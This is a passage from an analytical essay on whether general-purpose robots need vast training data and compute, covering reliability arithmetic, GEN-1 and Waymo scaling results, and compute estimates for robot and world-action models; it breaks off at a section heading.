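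Michael doesn't treat this outcome as certain. Michael considers it "a very real possibility" that advanced robots need data that people can collect only by slow methods such as teleoperation. Coding agents had been useful in many neighbouring fields without dramatically speeding up robotics, which may be evidence that they do. Robot models might also become very good through ordinary scaling first, in which case help from language models would hardly matter.

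GPT-6.2 Astra's results weaken the point about coding agents. Playground combines results from many benchmarks into a rating based on how often one model outscores another. For two years, the leading model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and most of the jump came from Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend. This looks like the break Michael described, although three months is a short period and the rating measures rank, not whether a robot is good enough to use.

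It is less clear whether the new models reached this level without robot data. A model that controls a robot by writing code should do about as well as its coding ability suggests. This was roughly true of the language models released before October, including the first GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which corresponds to about nine times the predicted odds of winning a comparison. Playground believes that AI companies have started to fine-tune their models for robots, but says public results can't confirm it. If Playground is right, part of the recent progress came from training on robot tasks, and only the developers know how much data that took. The first GPT-6 Astra is therefore better evidence that general ability carries over to robots, even though its success rates were lower.

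Roboticists disagree about whether robots will still need a separate small model. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects robots to keep a small model on board, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot. A small model also keeps working when the internet connection fails. It would still need training, but perhaps on fewer kinds of situations if the large model handled the unusual ones.

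### What engineers can supply without data

Goldberg recommends combining learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods based on geometry and physics that people can fully understand. One of his examples is inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths a and b, and a target at distance r from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by an angle θ where

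cos θ = (r² − a² − b²) / (2ab)

If both segments are 30 centimetres long and the target is 30 centimetres away, cos θ is −0.5 and the elbow bends 120 degrees from straight. The formula works for every position the arm can reach, including those it has never moved to. A policy that outputs joint angles has to learn this relationship from recordings.

Language models benefit from the same division of labour. In the demonstrations that 机器之心 describes, Astra chose where the gripper should go and inverse kinematics set the joint angles. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra did worse when it had to set the angles itself. Measuring tools also help. When Berman and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the image, its success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. The improvement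 required no robot data, though a physical robot would need a depth sensor to supply the distances. So some of the best evidence that language models can control robots also supports Goldberg's methods.

A Stanford project called HomeBody goes further and packages a Unitree G1's skills as commands that GPT-6 can call. 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* lists a spatial memory for navigation. It also lists visual servoing for grasping, which repeatedly corrects the hand's path using the camera's view.

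Engineering seems to work less well for deciding what to do. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, compared Astra with a conventional control system on a physical two-armed robot. On a test that required selecting the right object, Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time and the conventional system 30 percent. But when Astra could only choose from a list of movements that engineers had defined in advance, it succeeded 25 percent of the time on an easier test. This was a small test by a company that sells AI data, but the pattern is plausible. Engineers can use geometry to work out how a robot should reach a cup, but a fixed list of movements can't cover everything that happens in a kitchen.

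Goldberg mainly argues that a robot built from modules is easier to make reliable enough to sell, because engineers can test, repair or replace one module without retraining the whole system. He cites Ambi's sorting machines and Waymo's taxis. The sorting machines still drop a package a few times an hour and then rely on a human operator, and the taxis also call on people in unfamiliar situations. His claim that Waymo combines the two methods is based only on what he has been told.

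Goldberg accepts the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general learning methods given enough data and compute have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human expertise. On this view, engineering reduces only the data a company must collect before its robots can earn money. This weakens premise 3 but does not reduce the data a general-purpose robot will eventually need.

His editorial appeared in the journal Science Robotics in August 2025 with a debate entitled *Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?* The Robot Report describes the dispute as one between collecting more data to train humanoids and relying on engineering to program them. Goldberg says the "true" side believes robots no longer need the old tools. That side can cite the unprogrammed recoveries that Tedrake reported. The other side believes mathematics, physics and models of the environment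 remain essential, and Goldberg says most roboticists still agree. Billard's point that physical tasks vary without limit supports this second view, because it implies that no dataset can contain every case.

It is also a problem for them, since engineers can't write a module for every case either. Inverse kinematics works so well because a robot's maker knows the length of every segment of the arm. Nobody has comparable measurements for a crumpled shirt or a sticking drawer. Goldberg criticizes simulation because contact is hard to model, but that difficulty equally affects a planner that relies on the same physics. Engineering can therefore spare a robot from learning about its own body and the layout of a room, but the equations help least with contact with unfamiliar objects, where the robot most needs data.

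## How much more data reliability requires

Premise 1 is that learning physical skills takes at least as much experience as learning language takes text. It looks weakest if a robot only has to succeed at a task occasionally, because robots have learned difficult tasks from a few hours of recordings. Owners will want more reliability than that. Levine told Patel that he imagines giving a household robot standing instructions, such as making dinner at six and doing laundry on Saturdays, and having it follow them for six months or a year. If that means 50 jobs a day, a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time will fail about 90 times in six months. To fail only about once, it must succeed 99.99 percent of the time.

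### Why rare situations matter most

A robot may be able to do a task but not do it reliably, even in one place. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" robots that have only cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without a sense of force, which he had expected both tasks to require. The company collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the challenges. Its robots succeeded only about half the time, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

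Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at its reverse. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own July 2026 figures for a humanoid that succeeded in 92 percent of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent at screwing one in.

Doing a task reliably anywhere is harder still. In one workplace, a robot meets the same objects and the same few problems every day, so a small dataset can cover nearly all of them. Millions of homes present countless unusual situations, such as a stuck drawer, two glasses jammed together, or a cat asleep on the laundry. Each is rare, but a robot will keep running into one or another.

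Suppose one such situation comes up once in 10,000 hours of housework, and a model needs 100 examples to learn how to handle it. Collecting them by recording ordinary housework would take a million hours. A situation ten times rarer would take 10 million hours, nearly all of them showing work the robot already does well. Developers can stage the rare situations they think of, which takes far less time, but they won't think of all of them.

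Scaling laws lead to a similar conclusion. Xiaomi's trend, which reached a 5 percent failure rate at roughly 4 million hours, would reach 1 percent at about 900 million, slightly more than Goldberg's 100,000 years. Reaching 0.01 percent would take about 4 quadrillion hours, which is every waking hour of everyone alive for most of a century. A curve through three points can't support a forecast that far. But if the true curve is anything like this one, more recordings of the same kind won't make a robot dependable, and developers will need a method that improves faster.

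### GEN-1 and the rule of three

Generalist's GEN-1, which the company released in April 2026, suggests that such methods exist, at least for simple tasks in one place. People wearing inexpensive recording devices supplied the more than 500,000 hours of pretraining data, which contained no robot recordings. Generalist then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data. Average success was 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor, GEN-0. These averages correspond to three tasks:

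| Task | GEN-0's design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The average failure rate therefore fell from 36 percent to 1 percent, while Generalist's dataset only about doubled. With Xiaomi's exponent of 0.3, doubling the data would have removed about a fifth of the failures. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, unless GEN-1's curve is far steeper than Xiaomi's. Generalist lists several possible causes, including reinforcement learning, human guidance, more computing power and new ways of running the model. Generalist doesn't make clear whether the one hour of robot data includes the robot's own practice. Even so, these results count against premise 1 for narrow jobs, because half a million hours is only 57 years of continuous time.

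Generalist also published long runs in which nobody had to intervene. The robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 100 phones, folded 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 vacuums and packed more than 1,800 blocks. A shortcut from statistics called the rule of three gives the most that such a run can prove. If a robot fails each attempt with probability p, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, its chance of n successes in a row is

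(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts drops to 5 percent when the failure rate is about 3/n. So after n attempts without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For the T-shirts, 3/86 is about 3.5 percent, so the run rules out only failure rates higher than that. A robot that failed on one shirt in 100 would still have a 42 percent chance of folding 86 in a row. The 1,800 blocks are stronger evidence, since they rule out failure rates above about one in 600. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes 30,000 attempts without a failure, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

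A company could run that test for a single task. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so 30,000 boxes would take roughly 100 hours. Testing a general-purpose robot on 1,000 different jobs would take 30 million attempts. At a minute each, testing one version of the robot in one set of conditions would take 500,000 hours, about as long as GEN-1's entire pretraining dataset.

The rule also assumes that the company didn't pick its best run from many, and that every attempt in the run succeeded. A run "without intervention" can still include failed attempts. Rivière and Denain describe an earlier robot from Dyna that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a success rate of 99.4 percent, so it must have folded about five napkins badly and continued.

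As a robot becomes more reliable, it gives developers fewer failures to study and correct. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails about 100 times in 10,000 attempts, while one that succeeds 99.99 percent of the time fails about once.

### Where robots work without help

Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 robot tasks in February 2026 and found only two in full commercial use: picking items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. Two more, delivering food and transporting people inside buildings, had reached pilot deployments. Robots did the other ten only in laboratories or limited trials. In those settings, they sorted packages, folded laundry and tidied a bedroom fairly well, but they could do only parts of cooking a simple meal or assembling IKEA furniture.

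Roboticists told the reviewers that warehouse robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent. Companies make this easier by designing the workplace around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks items, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Dyna's laundry robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed inspection, but towels vary much less than a family's laundry.

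The review identifies transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck. A factory can keep its layout fixed for years, but families buy new pans and move the furniture. Physical Intelligence had shown some transfer in folding and tidying, including a robot that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Nobody had properly tested transfer for most other household tasks.

But a household robot may not need 99.99 percent reliability at every task. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot costing about $20,000 would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability. That seems plausible for folding, since a crooked sleeve does no harm. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for carrying hot pans, so the amount of data a robot needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do.

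Mistakes on a production line are expensive. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, along with a proof of concept at two working Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, but that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving.

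Without the number of trials, nobody outside the project can calculate how uncertain the 96 percent is. It is also unclear whether the figure describes single brackets or whole containers. If it describes brackets, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about two thirds of the time.

*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training and fell only slightly on the real production line. This is encouraging, but keeping a skill on the line it was meant for is easier than keeping it in any factory. The model's laboratory results varied more. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox rose from 0 percent with the previous baseline to 93 percent, while success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52 percent. The dustpan result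 shows that a new ability can appear within one generation of models and still be far from reliable.

### What pretraining adds when conditions change

If rare situations are the main problem, pretraining on many tasks should help most when a robot meets something unfamiliar. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute tested this more carefully than most companies do. Its team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them for individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison covered 1,800 trials on real robots and about 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the testers didn't know which policy was running, and the policies ran in random order from matching starting positions.

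The team tested both kinds of policy on 16 simulated tasks that had appeared in pretraining. The pretrained policies did significantly better than the single-task ones on three tasks under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed the conditions. Success still fell on most tasks for both kinds of policy under the changed conditions, so pretraining reduced the damage from unfamiliar conditions but didn't eliminate it.

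Pretraining also reduced the data needed for new tasks. On five complex simulated tasks, the pretrained policies matched the single-task ones with less than 30 percent of the demonstrations. On a real robot that set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. If a company needs separate data for every rare situation, cutting that data by 70 to 85 percent would matter a great deal.

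The pretrained policies also had some strange failures. One succeeded only 33.5 percent of the time at turning a cup upside down, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position. The single-task policy did much better, which suggests that broader training doesn't improve every skill.

Toyota's team chose tasks hard enough to produce success rates of around 50 percent, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that level. Its results therefore don't show whether pretraining helps a robot get from 99 to 99.99 percent. The team ran each policy 50 times per real task in each set of conditions, which is a lot for robotics, but even 50 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above 6 percent.

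### Self-driving as the hard example

Developers have more real-world data for driving than for any other physical task, and driving requires extreme reliability. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

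In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how driving models at Waymo improve with scale. Their dataset covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by cars with human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to use five seconds of traffic data to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

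The prediction error fell as a power law in compute, as it does for language models. For each compute budget C, the researchers also found the model size N and the number of training examples D that gave the lowest error:

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers conclude from the ratio of the exponents that model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset.

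The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same compute. A smaller model uses less compute per example, so it can train on more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore conclude that driving models need significantly more data than language models do. This is probably the most direct evidence for premise 1 from any physical task, but it concerns how best to divide a given compute budget between model size and data, and doesn't establish how large that budget must be. Waymo's 541 million training examples contained about 460 billion tokens, only a thirtieth of the text used for Llama 3.1, and many of those tokens were duplicates because the examples overlapped.

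The researchers suspect that rare situations are part of the reason. Most driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so a model must train on a lot of it to encounter enough rare situations. They suggest that choosing more difficult scenes might let a model learn more from less data. If they are right, the need for so much data comes partly from how developers select recordings.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested the models in closed loop, where a model's own decisions determine what happens next. Each model drove a simulated car among other road users for 30 seconds at a time. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. As pretraining compute increased, failures decreased along a curve similar to that of the prediction error. Earlier driving studies had often found that better prediction didn't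 lead to better driving, but they compared models with different designs, while Waymo's researchers changed only the scale.

Two details make the result less encouraging for reaching very high reliability this way. A car that is merely too cautious counts as a failure, so fewer failures doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The curves also fit better with a constant added, which suggests that more compute couldn't remove some of the error. The researchers think this remaining error may come from limits of their dataset and of the simplified description of traffic the models received, in which case better data could lower it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern in another simulator, where a model that imitated recorded drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

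Waymo's study also suggests that models can learn about more situations from observing other road users, without more demonstrations. Waymo trained models only on the other road users its cars had observed, then tested how well the models predicted the cars' own movements. Ten observed miles helped about as much as two to three miles of demonstrations. Robots can similarly learn from video of people, but a robot's body differs more from a person's than one car differs from another, and all of Waymo's observations came from its own sensors.

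### Why manipulation may be faster or slower than driving

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Patel asked Levine why household robots wouldn't take as long. Levine replied that machine perception was poor in 2009, and that engineers could build a good demonstration but the system broke down when they extended it to new places. He acknowledged that this makes 2025 a better starting point but doesn't make robotics easier than driving. His median estimate for a robot that can run a household on its own was five years, or 2030.

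He expects faster progress mainly because robots can recover from many household mistakes, and a robot that corrects a mistake also learns to avoid it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could help. If a robot fails 5 percent of its attempts, notices each failure and can try twice more, it will fail the whole job only 0.0125 percent of the time:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That is close to 99.99 percent success without additional training data. With an exponent of 0.3, reaching the same rate on the first attempt would take hundreds of millions of times as much data.

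The calculation works only if the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Retrying removes failures caused by clumsiness, but a robot that has never encountered a child lock will probably fail to open the cupboard on the third attempt for the same reason as on the first. If one job in 100 involves something the robot can't handle at all, its failure rate stays at 1 percent or more however often it tries.

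Levine proposes using common sense from language models to handle unfamiliar situations. A robot could use a model trained on text about slippery floors to guess what will happen if it walks past a warning sign, so it wouldn't have to learn by falling. No self-driving car could do this in 2009. This ability could greatly reduce the number of rare situations that developers must record, but predicting that a jar might slip isn't enough to determine how hard to hold it.

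Levine points out that a robot can also start with a narrower job than a car can. Waymo started in only a few cities, but its cars had to handle whatever happened on those streets from the first passenger on. A robot in a laundry can fold only towels and leave the rest of the work to people.

Levine concedes that in some ways manipulation is "a much, much harder problem" than driving. A robot has to touch nearly everything it works with, while drivers try to avoid contact. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. A driver mainly controls steering and speed, whereas OpenAI's robot hand alone had 20 joints to control. Roads also have markings and shared rules, but the insides of kitchen cupboards are not standardized.

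Some household mistakes can't be undone. Rivière and Denain single out cooking, where a robot can burn a meal and the worst accidents are dangerous. A robot strong enough to lift a full laundry basket can also hurt someone, so it needs to be very reliable around people even when mistakes in the task itself are easy to fix.

A company could start selling robots before they reach 99.99 percent if people handle the remaining cases remotely. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months this way, with people taking control in many unusual situations. In a home with 50 jobs a day, a robot with 99 percent success would need help about every other day. One operator could look after many such robots, and with each call the company could record a situation that was missing from the training data, without also recording 10,000 hours of ordinary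 housework. The robot would have to detect that it needed help, though, which Dyna's napkin folder apparently didn't do when it folded a napkin badly.

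## How much computing power robot training uses and may need

Premise 5 is that training on more data takes more computing power. If so, a company that collects hundreds of millions of hours of data to make its robots reliable must also pay to process it. Robot models have so far used much less computing power than language models. This could be because robots need little, or because developers don't yet have enough data to use more.

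### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models whose developers had tested them on a physical manipulation task. It fitted one trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest of their time and another to the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025, the trend was at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the robot models and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP for AI models of any kind, so the largest robot models typically used about 1 percent as much compute as the largest AI models.

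| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 580,000 times as much |
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 times |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 880 times |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 8,200 times |
| GR00T-N1.5, NVIDIA's humanoid model | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 860 times |
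| Grok 4, xAI's language model | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | the same |

Some robot models in the table are well below 1 percent. The 1 percent figure is also uncertain. Within the 90 percent confidence interval for the robot line, the gap could be about 20 to 400 times. Robot models aren't catching up, because both lines rise by a factor of four to five a year.

These totals include the pretraining that robot models inherit. If a set of parameters affects the robot's movements, Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train them, whoever did the training. RT-2's total includes the compute for the vision-language model it started from and for the earlier models that went into that one. PaLM-SayCan's total is high because it includes the large language model that planned its steps. Robot-specific training takes much less compute. In the ten cases where Epoch AI examined it separately, the largest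 amount was about 10^23 FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5, which is about a sixth of that model's total and 1/5,000 of Grok 4's.

Other choices make the robot totals too low. Epoch AI leaves out the compute that developers spend on simulation or on generating training data. NVIDIA's video models produced some of the data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest of those video models took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than 20 times the total listed for GR00T-N1. Epoch AI also couldn't estimate the compute behind Gemini Robotics. Google built that model on Gemini 2.0, so it might well have topped the list.

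The rule about inherited training matters more now that GPT-6 Astra can control robots. Under that rule, a robot that runs on Astra counts as having used as much compute as a frontier language model, so the gap disappears even if no one has spent more on robotics. Any robot built on a large language model will need at least as much compute as the language model does, so it is more useful to ask how much compute a developer must add to make the model work on a robot.

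### World-action models in 2026

Epoch AI's robot entries end in June 2025, before world-action models became popular. These models should need more compute because they predict video as well as actions. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* estimates how much more, using DreamZero as an example. NVIDIA made DreamZero by further training Wan, an open video-generation model with 14 billion parameters, on robot recordings. This training took 100,000 steps, each using 128 sequences of about 8,400 tokens, for a total of about 107 billion tokens.

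6 × 14 billion parameters × 107 billion tokens ≈ 9 × 10^21 FLOP

Training a version of π0 on DROID, one of the datasets used for DreamZero, took between 3 × 10^20 and 8 × 10^20 FLOP, depending on the settings. DreamZero used 12 to 28 times as much. Its sequences were 12 times as long, because each contained video instead of a couple of still images, and its model was nearly five times as large.

Including the compute used to pretrain the video model brings the total to roughly 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The figure is uncertain because NVIDIA took the number of pretraining tokens from a different video model. NVIDIA compares this total with the 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP that researchers used to train a small vision-language-action model from scratch, starting with text. The smaller model used about a seventh of the compute because it had fewer than 2 billion parameters, even though it processed more tokens.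 The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning from video takes more compute.

The largest RoboJEPA model, from October 2026, used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the separate pretrained model that turns its camera images into features. The published figures for 2026 are thus no higher than those for 2025, but the companies with the most data have disclosed little. Generalist AI did report in its GEN-0 announcement that its system can train on 6.85 years of recordings per day. At that speed, one pass through its 270,000 hours would take four and a half days. With 7 billion parameters and a guessed rate of 2,560 tokens per second of recording, a pass would use about 10^23 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure for the robot-specific training of GR00T-N1.5. Generalist AI may have made several passes.

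DreamZero also shows that compute can sometimes replace robot data. NVIDIA says the version ranked in RoboArena, which compares policies on physical robots, was trained on no robot data except DROID. It scored 1750 points in April 2026, against 1622 for π0.5, which was trained on data from a much broader mix of robots. If the points work like chess ratings, DreamZero would win about two comparisons in three. The two models differ in many other ways, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such models need. But if the result holds up, a developer short of robot data can buy more compute instead, which premise 5 doesn't allow for.

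### What a million hours would take

The rule of thumb from the first section gives a rough forecast of the compute for larger datasets:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

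A robot model with 10 billion parameters that made one pass through a million hours of video would process 9.2 trillion tokens, at 2,560 tokens per second of video.

6 × 10 billion × 9.2 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The next table repeats the calculation for Goldberg's 100,000 years and for two other token rates from the section comparing robot experience with text.

| Tokens per second | One million hours | 100,000 years (877 million hours) |
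|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 2,560 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 23,040 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^27 |

At the middle rate, training on a million hours of data would take about as much compute as GR00T-N1.5 did, an amount any large AI company can afford. Training on the full 100,000 years would take about as much as Grok 4 did.

Grok 4 may be a poor comparison, though, because its total is an outside estimate and some language models need much less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post notes that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. IT之家's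 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' models may need more compute for the same ability.

The 100,000-year run would take nearly five times 10^26 FLOP at 2,560 tokens a second, but about a fiftieth of 10^26 FLOP at 10 tokens a second. Real systems may fall in between, because developers compress video before training on it. Wan's encoder, for example, merges every four frames into one. If that cut the rate from 2,560 to 640 tokens a second, 100,000 years of video would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. So even if a robot needs as much data as Goldberg's figure suggests, whether it would take more compute than a language model depends on how many tokens the developer makes from each second of video.

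The same arithmetic suggests that training on an hour of video once costs less than recording it. NVIDIA estimates that 10^21 FLOP takes about 936 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. At the middle rate, each recorded hour then needs about half an hour on one chip, which costs about $2.60 at $5 per chip-hour. The cheapest footage in the section on data costs was about $14 an hour. One pass through 100,000 years of video would cost about $2.3 billion in compute, compared with at least $12.5 billion to record it.

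This estimate leaves out experiments, which can multiply the total. Hugging Face's shirt-folding team used about 38 GPU-hours for every hour of data it recorded, over 70 times the rate in this estimate, although its model was smaller. A company would have to try many designs on smaller datasets before training on 100,000 years of data, though it wouldn't repeat the full run dozens of times.

### Why robots could need much more

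The forecast keeps the model at 10 billion parameters however much data there is, but developers of language models usually enlarge the model as the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in proportion, so ten times the text needs about 100 times the compute. For driving, the exponents that Baniodeh and colleagues measured at Waymo imply nearly 190 times the compute for ten times the data. If a robot model grew in proportion to its data between a million hours and 100,000 years, the final training run would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 800 times as much as Grok 4, and premise 5 would be true by a wide margin.

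Results from Generalist AI suggest that robots may need large models. Its GEN-0 model with 1 billion parameters stalled, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The language models known to stall had only around 10 million parameters. Generalist AI connects this difference with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that perception and movement are harder for machines than logic or chess. On this reading, what people do without effort requires more computation than abstract reasoning, and physical common sense appears only above a high threshold of compute.

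The experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion. A model stalls when it can't absorb more data, so the size at which this happens should depend on how much data it gets. The language models may have stalled at a smaller size because researchers trained them on less data. A fair comparison would need to match the amount of data in a common unit. Even if the threshold is real, a model with 6 billion parameters is small compared with the largest language models. The result suggests that a capable robot can't use a tiny model, but not that it needs more compute than a chatbot.

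RoboJEPA offers somewhat better evidence of thresholds. The models of Zholus and colleagues learned to move an arm to a given position at around 10^20 FLOP and to push an object at about 10^22. Between those points, in simulation, they learned to move while holding an object at around 3 × 10^20 and began to find their way around an obstacle at about 10^21. Each skill seems to require the model to capture more of the scene, from its own arm to how other objects move. The models that learned to push did so at about the same amount of compute whatever their size, which suggests that the threshold depends on compute and not on the number of parameters. However, only the three largest models trained for that long.

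Pushing an object is a very simple skill. On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67 percent of trials but completed a pick-and-place task in only 27 percent. If tying a shoelace or cooking needs several more steps of this kind, and each takes three to ten times the compute of the last, the requirement could reach 10^26 FLOP fairly quickly. But nobody has measured how much compute such skills need, and other kinds of model may need less. π0.5 completed 53 percent of the pick-and-place trials after further training on DROID, although it had the easier goal of following a text instruction and never lifted an object when told to.

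Trial and error in simulation could become the largest use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand on 13,000 years of practice took only 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting the simulation itself. It took so little compute because the policy was small and received a short list of positions instead of images. If a 10-billion-parameter model practised for 13,000 years while processing camera images at 2,560 tokens a second, training it would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training two such skills would take more than the 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gives for most Claude models.

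Developers have ways to avoid this. They can let small policies practise without images, then train one large model to imitate them. The walking study did this with specialists for hundreds of robot bodies. A model that has already learned the basics from people should also need far less practice than the cube hand, which learned from scratch.

### How fast a robot has to think

A robot must react quickly to events such as a cup falling, while a language model can take a minute to answer a hard question. The need to react quickly limits the size of the model that controls the robot, which is N in the formula.

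Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters that watches video at 2,560 tokens a second performs about 5 × 10^13 operations a second, roughly a sixth of what NVIDIA assumes an H100 delivers in practice. A model with 100 billion parameters would need almost two H100s, each of which can draw 700 watts, which is a lot for a battery-powered robot.

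Models that generate video are even slower, because they start from random noise and clean it up in several passes. NVIDIA cites measurements in which two common types of world-action model took 590 to 800 milliseconds to produce each short sequence of actions, compared with about 190 for π0.5. A robot can carry out one sequence while it computes the next, but if something slips, most of a second may pass before it responds. *ZimaBlue* (2026) links this problem to the way many designs tie together predicting how a scene will develop and correcting small errors in movement, which naturally happen on different timescales.

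Several teams have therefore made the part that runs on the robot smaller. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) describes a world-action model with about 1 billion parameters that predicts the future at low resolution and learned its video skills from a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan. *One from Infinity* (2026) leaves a pretrained video model unchanged and adds a network of about 60 million parameters that turns the video model's predictions into movements. The team could train that network on a single GPU, and the policy runs more than 25 times a second on a workstation graphics card.

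Training compute can still grow if models have to stay small, though. A developer can train a small model on more data, or train a large one first and have the small one learn from it, as in *Efficient-WAM*. A large model can also run in a data centre instead of on the robot. Zholus and colleagues connected their robot directly to a GPU cluster, where the 8-billion-parameter model needed several seconds to plan a few steps. That is too slow for catching a falling cup but fast enough for deciding which cupboard to open. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to doubt that robot models will grow in proportion to their data, but only a moderate reason to expect low training compute.

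### Better methods and shared pretraining

A given ability also takes less compute as methods improve. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress in language models to better algorithms, not just to more compute. RoboJEPA gives a small example from robotics. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead takes more compute per step than predicting two, so the team did it only in the final phase. Beyond about 10^21 FLOP, this gave a lower error for the same total compute. Better algorithms don't necessarily help robots catch up with language models, since both benefit, but they make any fixed forecast in FLOP too high after a few years.

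Sharing a video model reduces the compute each developer needs, even when the total stays the same. UniPi, a 2023 forerunner of today's world-action models, needed a video generator trained from scratch. NVIDIA estimates that this took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than most robotics laboratories could afford. DreamZero's developers started from the existing video model Wan, and their own training took about a twentieth as much compute. The network in *One from Infinity* takes sharing further, because many tasks can use the same video model without changing it. Somebody still has to pay for the video model, but companies also build such models to make films and advertisements. Robotics can therefore benefit from a great deal of compute without paying for it, much as it does with vision-language models.

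### Why low compute today doesn't mean robots need little

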